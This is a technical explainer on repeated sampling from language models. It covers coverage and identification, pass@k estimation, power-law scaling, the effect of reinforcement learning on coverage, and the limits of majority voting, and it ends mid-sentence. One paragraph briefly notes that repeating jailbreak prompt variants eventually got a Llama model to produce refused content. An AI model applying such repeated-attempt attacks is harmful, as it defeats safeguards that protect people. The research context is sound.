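# Coverage and identification when language models produce many candidate answers

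## What are coverage and identification?

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same problem several times and keeping one of its answers. A programmer may have a model write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. A system for mathematics problems may collect forty solutions and return the most common result. Either method returns a correct answer only if the model produces one and the system picks it. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the answers is correct. Identification is the probability that the system picks a correct answer, given that there is one. Extra answers never lower coverage, but many of them may be wrong, which gives the system more wrong answers to pick by mistake.

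### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already written, so a different draw early in a solution can lead to a different method and result.

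The temperature, usually written t, controls how random the choice of each token is. In the formula from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a token with score u has probability proportional to exp(u/t). If three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at t = 1, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at t = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at t = 2. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) describes the two common ones. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold.

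Repeated answers can differ even at temperature zero, where the sampling procedure always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to varying server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, a model gives each possible answer with some probability. This distribution over answers is the model's policy on the problem. Different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it. The policy's most common answer need not be correct. For example, a model might reach 12 in half of its attempts and the correct answer, 15, in only a third.

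### Candidates, agents and selectors

A candidate is one complete answer drawn from a model for a given problem. The pool is the set of all n candidates for that problem. They may come from one agent or several, where an agent is one model instance with its own prompt, history or tools. If M agents draw K candidates each, then n = M × K, so three agents with four samples each give a pool of twelve. Those twelve may carry less information than twelve independent draws, for example because the agents share a misconception and make the same mistake. The effective number of samples is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the pool's correlated draws for a stated purpose.

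A selector is whatever picks the final answer from the pool. The simplest is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer even if it has less than half the votes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for language models as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method samples several chains of reasoning, discards the reasoning and counts the final answers. The hope is that correct chains agree on their result more often than mistaken ones do. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A plain vote does little for code because two correct programs rarely match character for character.

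Best-of-n selection draws n candidates, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early system of this kind for grade-school mathematics. They sampled solutions to training problems, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, they ranked the candidates by the second model's predictions. A reward model, which is trained to score answers, can fill the same role. A general-purpose language model can also read the candidates and pick the best, in which case it is called a model judge.

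The word "verifier" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any function that scores an answer. Here it means, more narrowly, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a suite of unit tests for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. A verifier is imperfect if it accepts some wrong candidates, as a test suite does when a faulty program passes every test.

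### Accuracy as a product

Let E be the event that the pool contains at least one correct candidate, and S the event that the system returns a correct answer. Coverage is p = P(E), and identification is q = P(S | E). If the system has to return one of the candidates, S cannot happen without E, because a pool of wrong answers offers nothing else to return. P(S) is therefore the same as P(S and E), and the definition of conditional probability gives

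accuracy = P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) = p × q.

This derivation does not require the candidates to be independent. Since q is at most 1, accuracy is at most p for any selector. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) conclude in *LLM-as-an-Improver* that better checking can bring a system's accuracy closer to p, but only new candidates can raise p. A selector that crashes or names no candidate counts as wrong, which lowers q, but the identity still holds.

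Writing accuracy as the product pq separates two kinds of failure that a single accuracy figure combines. *GRACE* (2026) makes this point about systems that answer questions over data tables. In a share 1 − p of cases, the pool contains no correct candidate, so a better selector would not help. In a share p(1 − q), the pool contains a correct candidate but the selector misses it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this second share, which equals coverage minus accuracy, the generation-verification gap.

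Identification, q, is an average over covered cases only, so problems with higher coverage, p, count for more when results are pooled. Suppose one problem has p = 1 and q = 1, and another has p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. Accuracy over the pair is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and coverage is 0.6, so identification is 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92. The plain average of the two q values is 0.75, and multiplying it by coverage gives 0.45 instead of the correct accuracy of 0.55.

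Identification depends on the pool as well as the selector. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) breaks best-of-n down by how many of the n candidates are correct and gives each count its own probability of successful selection. A selector usually has an easier task when nine candidates in ten are right than when one is, and even picking at random has a fairly high q when most candidates are correct.

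The split took some years to become explicit. Cobbe and colleagues already wrote of a model's "coverage of the solution space". *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) named coverage and precision as the two properties that decide whether repeated sampling works, and used "precision" to mean the ability to find the correct samples. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the names "coverage probability" and "identification probability", defining them for a pool that several agents fill. In 2026 whole studies were organised around the split, but the vocabulary still varies. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "identifiability", and *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "conversion".

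### When the final answer is not one of the candidates

Some systems give the pool to a model and have it write a new answer. The identity then fails, because the new answer can be correct when every candidate is wrong. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, distinguishes three ways such a model can succeed. It may copy a correct candidate, combine sound steps from several flawed ones, or solve the problem again without using the candidates. One of the paper's test tasks isolates the second way by making the answer the sum of two numbers that appear in different wrong candidates.

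For these systems, accuracy = pq + (1 − p)r, where q is now the probability that the final answer is correct when the pool contains a correct candidate, and r is the probability that the new answer is correct when the pool contains none. High accuracy no longer shows that the system is good at recognising correct candidates, since some of it may come from cases where the pool had none. Accuracy is again pq if the system adds its new answers to the pool and then selects from the result, provided that p is the probability that the enlarged pool contains a correct candidate. Tomihari and Ichikawa's method works roughly this way. A model repairs the leading candidates, and a selector chooses again from the repaired versions and the original winner.

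### A worked example

In an invented example, a model never solves a fifth of the problems in a set. It is right in 30 per cent of attempts on another two-fifths, and in 70 per cent on the remaining two-fifths. A single attempt is therefore right 40 per cent of the time. Four independent attempts per problem give a coverage of 0.70, and sixteen give 0.80, because nearly every problem the model can solve then has at least one correct candidate.

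Suppose the selector's identification is 0.70 with four candidates. Accuracy is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. What happens at sixteen depends on q:

| Candidates | Coverage p | Identification q | Accuracy p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.6125 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

When coverage rises from 0.70 to 0.80, accuracy stays at 0.49 if identification falls by one eighth, from 0.70 to 0.49/0.80 = 0.6125. In general, when coverage rises from p to p′, accuracy falls if the new identification is below pq/p′, where q is the original identification.

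If the sixteen candidates include the original four, the 70 per cent of problems that had a correct candidate before still have one, and another 10 per cent have gained one. If the selector does as well as before on the first group and never finds the correct candidate in the second, accuracy stays at 0.49 and q falls to 0.6125. For accuracy to fall, the twelve extra candidates must cause the selector to fail on some problems that it used to get right. For example, if its success rate falls to 0.65 on the problems covered from the start and is 0.25 on the newly covered ones, accuracy is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.48.

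*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how extra candidates can add noise, with added distractors displacing a correct answer. Even without displacement, imperfect selection limits the benefit of sampling. If q, the probability of selecting a correct answer when one is present, is fixed at 0.70, accuracy can't exceed 0.70, whatever the coverage.

### Estimating coverage with pass@k

Researchers estimate coverage from a finite number of draws, and the usual measure is pass@k. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for programs that a model wrote from pseudocode: a problem counts as solved if any of k generated programs passes the unit tests. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

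pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all k-candidate subsets that contain no correct candidate. If fewer than k of the candidates are wrong, no such subset exists and the estimate is 1. The benchmark figure is the average over problems.

If two of five candidates are correct and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong candidates, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. A shortcut uses the observed success rate of 0.4 to compute 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This result is lower because the shortcut in effect puts the first candidate back before drawing the second, so it can draw the same wrong candidate twice.

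Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is right on average and that the shortcut is too low on average. For example, suppose a model is right half the time, so that true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw only two candidates. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, both are right a quarter of the time, and exactly one is right half the time. In these three cases, the estimator returns 0, 1 and 1, and the shortcut returns 0, 1 and 0.75. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the estimator averages 0.75 and the shortcut averages 0.625.

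The estimator works because any k of n independent draws from one policy are a fair sample of k draws. This condition fails when a pool mixes agents with different policies. The formula then describes a random subset of the pool, which may differ from a pool with a set number of candidates from each agent. Averaging success rates across problems before computing coverage can overstate it. In the worked example, putting the overall success rate of 0.40 into the formula for independent draws gives 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87 for four candidates, far above the true 0.70, because it ignores the problems that the model never solves.

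Pass@k is also called oracle accuracy because it is the accuracy of an oracle, an imaginary selector that returns a correct candidate whenever the pool has one. Deployed systems don't have such a selector.

### Oracle-gap recovery

Identification does not show how much a selector adds to a single attempt. In the worked example, picking one of the four candidates at random is right 40 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt, and that already amounts to a q of 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a measure that starts from the single attempt instead:

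oracle-gap recovery = (system accuracy − single-attempt accuracy) / (coverage − single-attempt accuracy).

Recovery is the selector's gain over a single attempt divided by the gain that perfect selection would bring. With four candidates, the example gives (0.49 − 0.40)/(0.70 − 0.40) = 0.30, so a selector with an identification of 0.70 achieves less than a third of the available gain. With sixteen candidates and the same accuracy of 0.49, recovery drops to 0.09/0.40, or about 0.23, because the available gain has risen from 0.30 to 0.40. Recovery is negative when a selector does worse than a single attempt, and undefined when coverage equals single-attempt accuracy, as it does for a pool of one.

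## How fast does coverage grow as more candidates are drawn?

On a single problem, coverage approaches 1 exponentially fast. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, it rises far more slowly, because the easy problems soon have a correct candidate and further gains must come from the hard ones.

### One problem

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability θ on each independent attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − θ, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^n, so

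coverage = 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

Each further candidate multiplies the miss rate, (1 − θ)^n, by 1 − θ. At θ = 0.2, about three more candidates halve the miss rate, and ten candidates give a coverage of 0.89. At θ = 0.01, halving the miss rate takes 69 more candidates, and reaching a coverage of 0.95 takes 299 in total.

The formula assumes that θ stays the same from one attempt to the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) tests this on the logs of a small Llama model that attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate hardly varied between sessions beyond what chance would produce.

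### A benchmark of mixed difficulty

For a whole benchmark, the miss rate is the average of (1 − θ)^n over the problems. A convenient model for the spread of θ is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many problems close to θ = 0. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^n only raises the exponent of (1 − θ), so the average is a ratio of two integrals of the same form:

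miss rate = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the integral of θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) from 0 to 1. For large n this ratio is close to a constant times n^(−α). The miss rate now falls as a power of n instead of exponentially.

The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a single attempt is right 20 per cent of the time. In the first, every problem has θ = 0.2. In the second, θ follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 2.

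| Candidates | Coverage, equal difficulty | Coverage, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With equal difficulty, halving the miss rate always takes about three more candidates. With mixed difficulty, it requires multiplying the total number of candidates by 2^(1/α), which is four here. This is because problems with a high θ are covered early, and the ones that remain are mostly hard. In the mixed benchmark, if the first n candidates on a problem are all wrong, the next is right with probability α/(α + β + n). That is 0.20 at the start, 0.04 after ten failures and about 0.005 after a hundred.

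### The measurements of 2024

Brown and colleagues found this slow rise across several orders of magnitude in the number of candidates. They used five tasks: two sets of mathematics word problems, formal proofs, competitive programming and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. They drew 10,000 independent candidates per problem from Llama-3 models on the first four. On SWE-bench Lite, they made 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which raised the share of solved issues from 15.9 to 56 per cent.

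On 128 problems from MATH, the harder of the two sets of word problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 79.8 per cent with 100 candidates to 95.3 per cent with 10,000, so the miss rate fell from 20.2 to 4.7 per cent. If the miss rate fell as a power law between those two points, the exponent was about 0.32, and each halving took about nine times as many candidates.

Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, majority voting and reward models improved accuracy only from 38.7 to 39.8 per cent. Identification, which is accuracy divided by coverage, fell from about 0.48 to 0.42, so almost none of the extra coverage became accuracy. Voting gained little because it picks the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

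Brown and colleagues fitted their curves with log(coverage) ≈ a·n^(−b), where a is negative. When coverage is close to 1, −log(coverage) is nearly equal to the miss rate, so the miss rate approximately follows the same kind of power law as in the Beta example. The fit was good for most models and tasks but poor for some, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

### Where the power law comes from

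*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why the averages follow a power law when the formula for one problem predicts an exponential. Its reanalysis of the 2024 data on Pythia, a family of small open models, found that each problem's miss rate fell exponentially, while the average over the 128 problems followed a power law.

Their explanation generalises the Beta example. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like C·θ^(b−1), then −log(coverage) behaves like C·Γ(b)·n^(−b) for large n, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in n implies that the density has this shape near zero. Only the hardest problems therefore determine how fast coverage grows in the long run. Making a model more reliable on problems it usually solves raises its single-attempt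 accuracy but does not change the exponent.

One exception supports this explanation. In jailbreaking, an attacker repeats variants of a prompt until a model produces content it should refuse. Against one Llama model, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow that decline.

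This theory can be used to predict coverage at large n from a small experiment. The usual method fits a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. The points on the curve reuse the same candidates, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The early part can also have the wrong slope. If the miss rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a small experiment mainly shows the quickly shrinking term, but coverage at large n depends on the slowly shrinking one.

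Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem and compute coverage from it. They also draw more candidates for the hardest problems, because whether θ is 0.25 or 0.75 makes little difference to coverage at large n. Using 10,000 candidates in total, they predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 candidates per problem much more accurately than earlier methods did. They could not separate the benefit of uneven sampling from that of the better fit on these real datasets, but in simulations uneven sampling helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones.

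### Curves for current models

Recent evaluations use far fewer attempts, because one attempt by an agent can involve a long session of running commands and editing files. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks from the TBLite benchmark. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs on auditing tasks, and *CUA-SWE* (2026) three on visual software engineering, including a set of game-building tasks.

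| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% (32) |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% (32) |
| FinancialAuditBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% (8) |
| FinancialAuditBench | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% (8) |
| FinancialAuditBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% (8) |
| FinancialAuditBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% (8) |
| CUA-SWE, games | GPT-6 Astra | 37.9% | 62.1% (3) |

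GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same single-attempt accuracy on the auditing tasks, 44 per cent, but after eight attempts GPT-6 Astra's coverage is twelve percentage points higher. Both models are far below the 99 per cent coverage that eight attempts would give if every task had a success rate of 0.44. GPT-6 Astra is also less consistent. It succeeded in all eight attempts on 13 per cent of tasks, against 18 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so more of its successes came from tasks that it solved only some of the time.

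*CWE-bench* (2026), in which agents repair security flaws, shows that single-attempt accuracy is a poor guide to how much retries will add. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were within three percentage points of each other on a single attempt. Over four attempts at each of 250 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt on 138 tasks and some but not all on another 44, for a coverage of 72.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every attempt on 132 and some but not all on another 66, for a coverage of 79.2 per cent.

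Retries can also make up for a weaker model. With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, exceeded the single-attempt accuracy of the much stronger GLM-5.2 on TBLite. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, it roughly matched GLM-5.2, scoring 61.8 per cent to the larger model's 62.3. The comparison assumes perfect selection for Tmax-9B, because the benchmark's grader determines whether any of its attempts passed.

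### The ceiling

A pure power law implies that enough candidates would solve every problem. If the policy gives correct answers zero probability on some share of the problems, coverage levels off at 1 minus that share. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every finite text some probability, so its success rate is never exactly zero. In practice, top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens, length limits cut off long solutions, and a success rate of one in a trillion is too low to be useful. In the 2024 experiments, no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

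No finite experiment can show that a success rate is zero. After n failures in a row, any rate up to about 3/n remains plausible, because a rate of 3/n would still produce n straight failures about 5 per cent of the time. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of two problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Both will usually show no success in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success and the second a 4 per cent chance.

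The research group Epoch AI found this limit on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems. Coverage rose from 29 to 46 per cent, but each doubling of the number of runs added less, from 5.4 points for the second run to 1.5 points for the last sixteen combined. Epoch AI then made 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all of them failed. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also saw coverage plateau on SWE-bench.

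Those 132 failures per problem rule out success rates above roughly 2 per cent but are little evidence about lower ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model's success rate is then 1 in 1,024, and it needs 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If it made only 132 attempts, the chance that all of them would fail is almost 90 per cent.

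The ceiling depends on the model and its tools. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system did. Newer models have also raised the ceiling. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro increased the number of problems solved by at least one model from 13 to 17, out of the 48 in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reports a total of 20.

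### When coverage counts lucky guesses

Coverage usually counts a candidate as correct if its final answer is right, so a model with enough attempts can score by guessing. Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case. On a question with four options, ten random guesses give a coverage of 94 per cent, and four candidates that each name a different option give 100 per cent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, removed multiple-choice items from their visual reasoning tests. FrontierMath avoids the problem by design, since its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

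Open-ended questions can be guessable too. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) noticed that the answers in MATH come largely from a small set of common values. They built a baseline that ignores the question and uses its k attempts to return the k most frequent answers in the dataset's training problems. They compared it with the 2024 samples on the same 128 problems. At k = 1,000, the baseline covered 73 per cent and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 97 per cent. A mixture of ten candidates from the model and 990 common answers covered 91 per cent, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from its first ten candidates.

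Every Pythia model did worse than the baseline. In a 2024 result, Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27 per cent with one attempt to 57 per cent with 10,000. That rise now looks more like guessing than hidden ability. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions by the larger Pythia-12B that ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine.

The baseline is hard to beat because it never repeats an answer, whereas a model often does. Stronger models also guess less. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered grade-school problems correctly, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90 per cent of them. Where guessing is common, though, it inflates coverage with correct candidates that a selector is unlikely to recognise, because their reasoning doesn't support the answer.

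### Does reinforcement learning narrow coverage?

Many current models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely, which raises single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues compared coverage before and after such training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher coverage at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew into the tens or hundreds and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. When the group trained a model itself, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

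Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole coverage curve.

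An invented example shows how accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has two methods, A, which solves 70 per cent of the problems, and B, which solves the other 30 per cent. If the model picks each method half the time, pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@10 is 0.999. If training makes it pick A nine times in ten, pass@1 rises to 0.66 but pass@10 falls to 0.895, because the model now rarely tries B on the problems that need it. Pass@2 is the same for both versions.

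Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version. If each method is the only one that works on some problems, any shift between methods that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problems. If those include the hardest problems, the base model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some k. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because shifting to a method that is at least as good as the others on every problem doesn't lower the success rate on any of them. Liu also assumes a fixed set of methods, so the theorem doesn't cover training that teaches a new one.

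Critics of Yue and colleagues have stressed that possibility. The team behind ProRL, a model with unusually long training on varied tasks, argued in 2025 that such training extends what a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that during ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. Training only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's, while continued training on problems that the model already solved caused the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a training method designed to keep the model able to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems.

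Yang tested whether the crossings were real or due to chance, requiring statistical evidence that one curve led at small k and trailed at larger k. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons. An 8,000-token limit made one base model look worse than it was, because it cut off 30.6 per cent of that model's attempts, against 12.2 per cent for its trained version. The crossing for that pair met the standard only with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

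With the longer limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at some point between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two models with 7 billion parameters did not. The losses came from very few problems. For each of the smaller models, there were 33 problems that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. On these problems, the trained models kept returning the same wrong answer. They did much better than the base model on other problems of equal difficulty. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while one of the trained models solved the first 105 times and never solved the second.

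Yang also trained five versions of one small model and measured coverage on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. The four trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind, although only one of the four crossings met the strict standard. The fifth, trained on reference solutions, led the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead. The largest deficit, 17 problems, is about half a percentage point, whereas reinforcement learning had raised that version's single-attempt accuracy by about 23 points. The narrowing of coverage is therefore real in some models but small, and it matters only to a system that draws hundreds of candidates and can recognise a rare correct one.

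## When does majority voting stop helping, and when does it do harm?

Majority voting stops helping once the pool is large enough to show which answer the model gives most often. Further votes only make that answer more certain to win. Accuracy on the problem then approaches 1 if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, accuracy approaches 0 even when the pool almost certainly contains a correct candidate.

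### Why a vote converges

Suppose a model answers a problem with A 40 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent of the time, and various rarer answers the rest of the time. In a pool of ten candidates, A gets four votes on average and B gets three, so B often wins by chance. In a pool of 1,000, A gets about 400 votes and B about 300. Each count typically varies by only about 15, so B almost never wins.

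In general, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the policy as the pool grows. An answer that is more probable than every other therefore eventually takes the lead and keeps it, whether or not it is correct.

Benchmark accuracy is an average over problems, so as the number of candidates grows, it approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. The ceiling depends on the policy, not the number of candidates.

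A majority vote over a very large number of answers can be more or less accurate than a single attempt. On a problem with success rate θ, it raises expected accuracy by 1 − θ if the most common answer is correct and lowers it by θ if that answer is wrong. Over a benchmark, it therefore lowers accuracy if the share of problems with a correct most common answer is below the single-attempt accuracy.

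### How many votes it takes

How fast the vote converges depends on the gap Δ between the probabilities of the two most common answers. Each new candidate changes the leader's margin over the runner-up by +1, −1 or 0, and by Δ on average. After n candidates the expected margin is nΔ, while its random variation grows only as √n. The margin clearly exceeds the variation once n is well above 1/Δ².

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that after n votes, the runner-up ties or beats the leader with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2), where Δ is the gap between their probabilities. Bringing this bound down to 5 per cent takes about 6/Δ² votes, which is 150 for a gap of 0.2 and 15,000 for a gap of 0.02. The bound can overstate the number needed. With two possible answers and a gap of 0.2, about 65 votes are enough. But the dependence on 1/Δ² can't be improved in general, because *Sample Complexity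 and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that some problems need that many votes, up to a constant factor. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that votes settle faster when accuracy is higher and when the temperature is lower. Both findings fit the formula, since a policy that concentrates on one answer has a wide gap in probability between its two most likely answers. Changing the temperature also changes the policy, so it can affect the accuracy that voting converges to as well as how fast it converges.

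Benchmark accuracy under majority voting usually changes smoothly as more answers are sampled, which hides what happens on individual problems. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) attributes the smoothness to averaging across problems. Accuracy on each problem moves towards 0 or 1, quickly where the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong and slowly where its answers are close to evenly split.

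### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority decisions in 1785. If jury members err independently and each is right with the same probability, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows when that probability is above one half, and 0 when it is below. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which studies how to combine human and machine decisions, lists the two conditions for effective voting as better-than-chance accuracy and errors that are not highly correlated.

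Condorcet's theorem applies to independent candidates for a single yes-or-no problem, because each is right with the same probability θ, but not to a whole benchmark, where θ varies between problems. If a model is right 65 per cent of the time overall, Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority vote of eleven candidates will be right 85 per cent of the time. But if half the problems have θ = 0.9 and the other half have θ = 0.4, the vote is right only 62 per cent of the time. The candidates' errors are independent on each problem but correlated across the benchmark, because all eleven are answers to the same easy or hard problem.

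The threshold of one half applies when there are only two possible answers. When there are more, the correct answer only needs to be more common than each wrong one. If a model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10 per cent and the correct one wins a vote over many samples. If one wrong answer gets 35 per cent, the correct answer loses, even though the model still gives it 30 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues relied on wrong answers being scattered when they introduced self-consistency.

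Scattering matters a great deal in practice. Bay and Yearick analysed a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45 per cent. More than half of the problems that a large vote got right were therefore ones the model usually got wrong.

### How extra votes can lower accuracy

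If a problem has two possible answers and a success rate of θ = 0.4, a vote of three is right when at least two candidates are, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is already worse than a single attempt. The table continues the calculation and compares it with an easy problem (θ = 0.9) and a benchmark with equal numbers of both.

| Votes | Vote accuracy, θ = 0.4 | Coverage, θ = 0.4 | Vote accuracy, θ = 0.9 | Vote accuracy, half and half |
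|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.784 | 0.972 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.922 | 0.991 | 0.654 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.623 |

On the hard problem, eleven candidates almost always include a correct one, but majority voting returns it only a quarter of the time. On the mixed benchmark, accuracy rises at three votes and then falls towards 0.5, the share of problems whose most common answer is correct.

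The rise and fall come from the different speeds at which the two kinds of problem converge. Two extra votes can change the result only when the margin is a single vote. If the correct answer is one behind, two correct votes rescue it, and if it is one ahead, two wrong votes defeat it. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 therefore changes accuracy by

C(2m − 1, m) × [θ(1 − θ)]^m × (2θ − 1).

The last factor makes the change positive when θ is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor makes the changes shrink faster when θ is far from one half. In the example, going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 0.072 on the easy problem and lowers it by 0.048 on the hard one. Going from three to five raises it by only 0.019 on the easy problem and lowers it by 0.035 on the hard one. After five votes, accuracy on the easy problem is close to its maximum, but accuracy on the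 hard one can still fall much further.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, used this argument to explain voting curves that rise and then fall. For a benchmark in which a share α of the problems has success rate p₁ > 1/2 and the rest has p₂ < 1/2, they derive the best number of votes when the curve has this shape:

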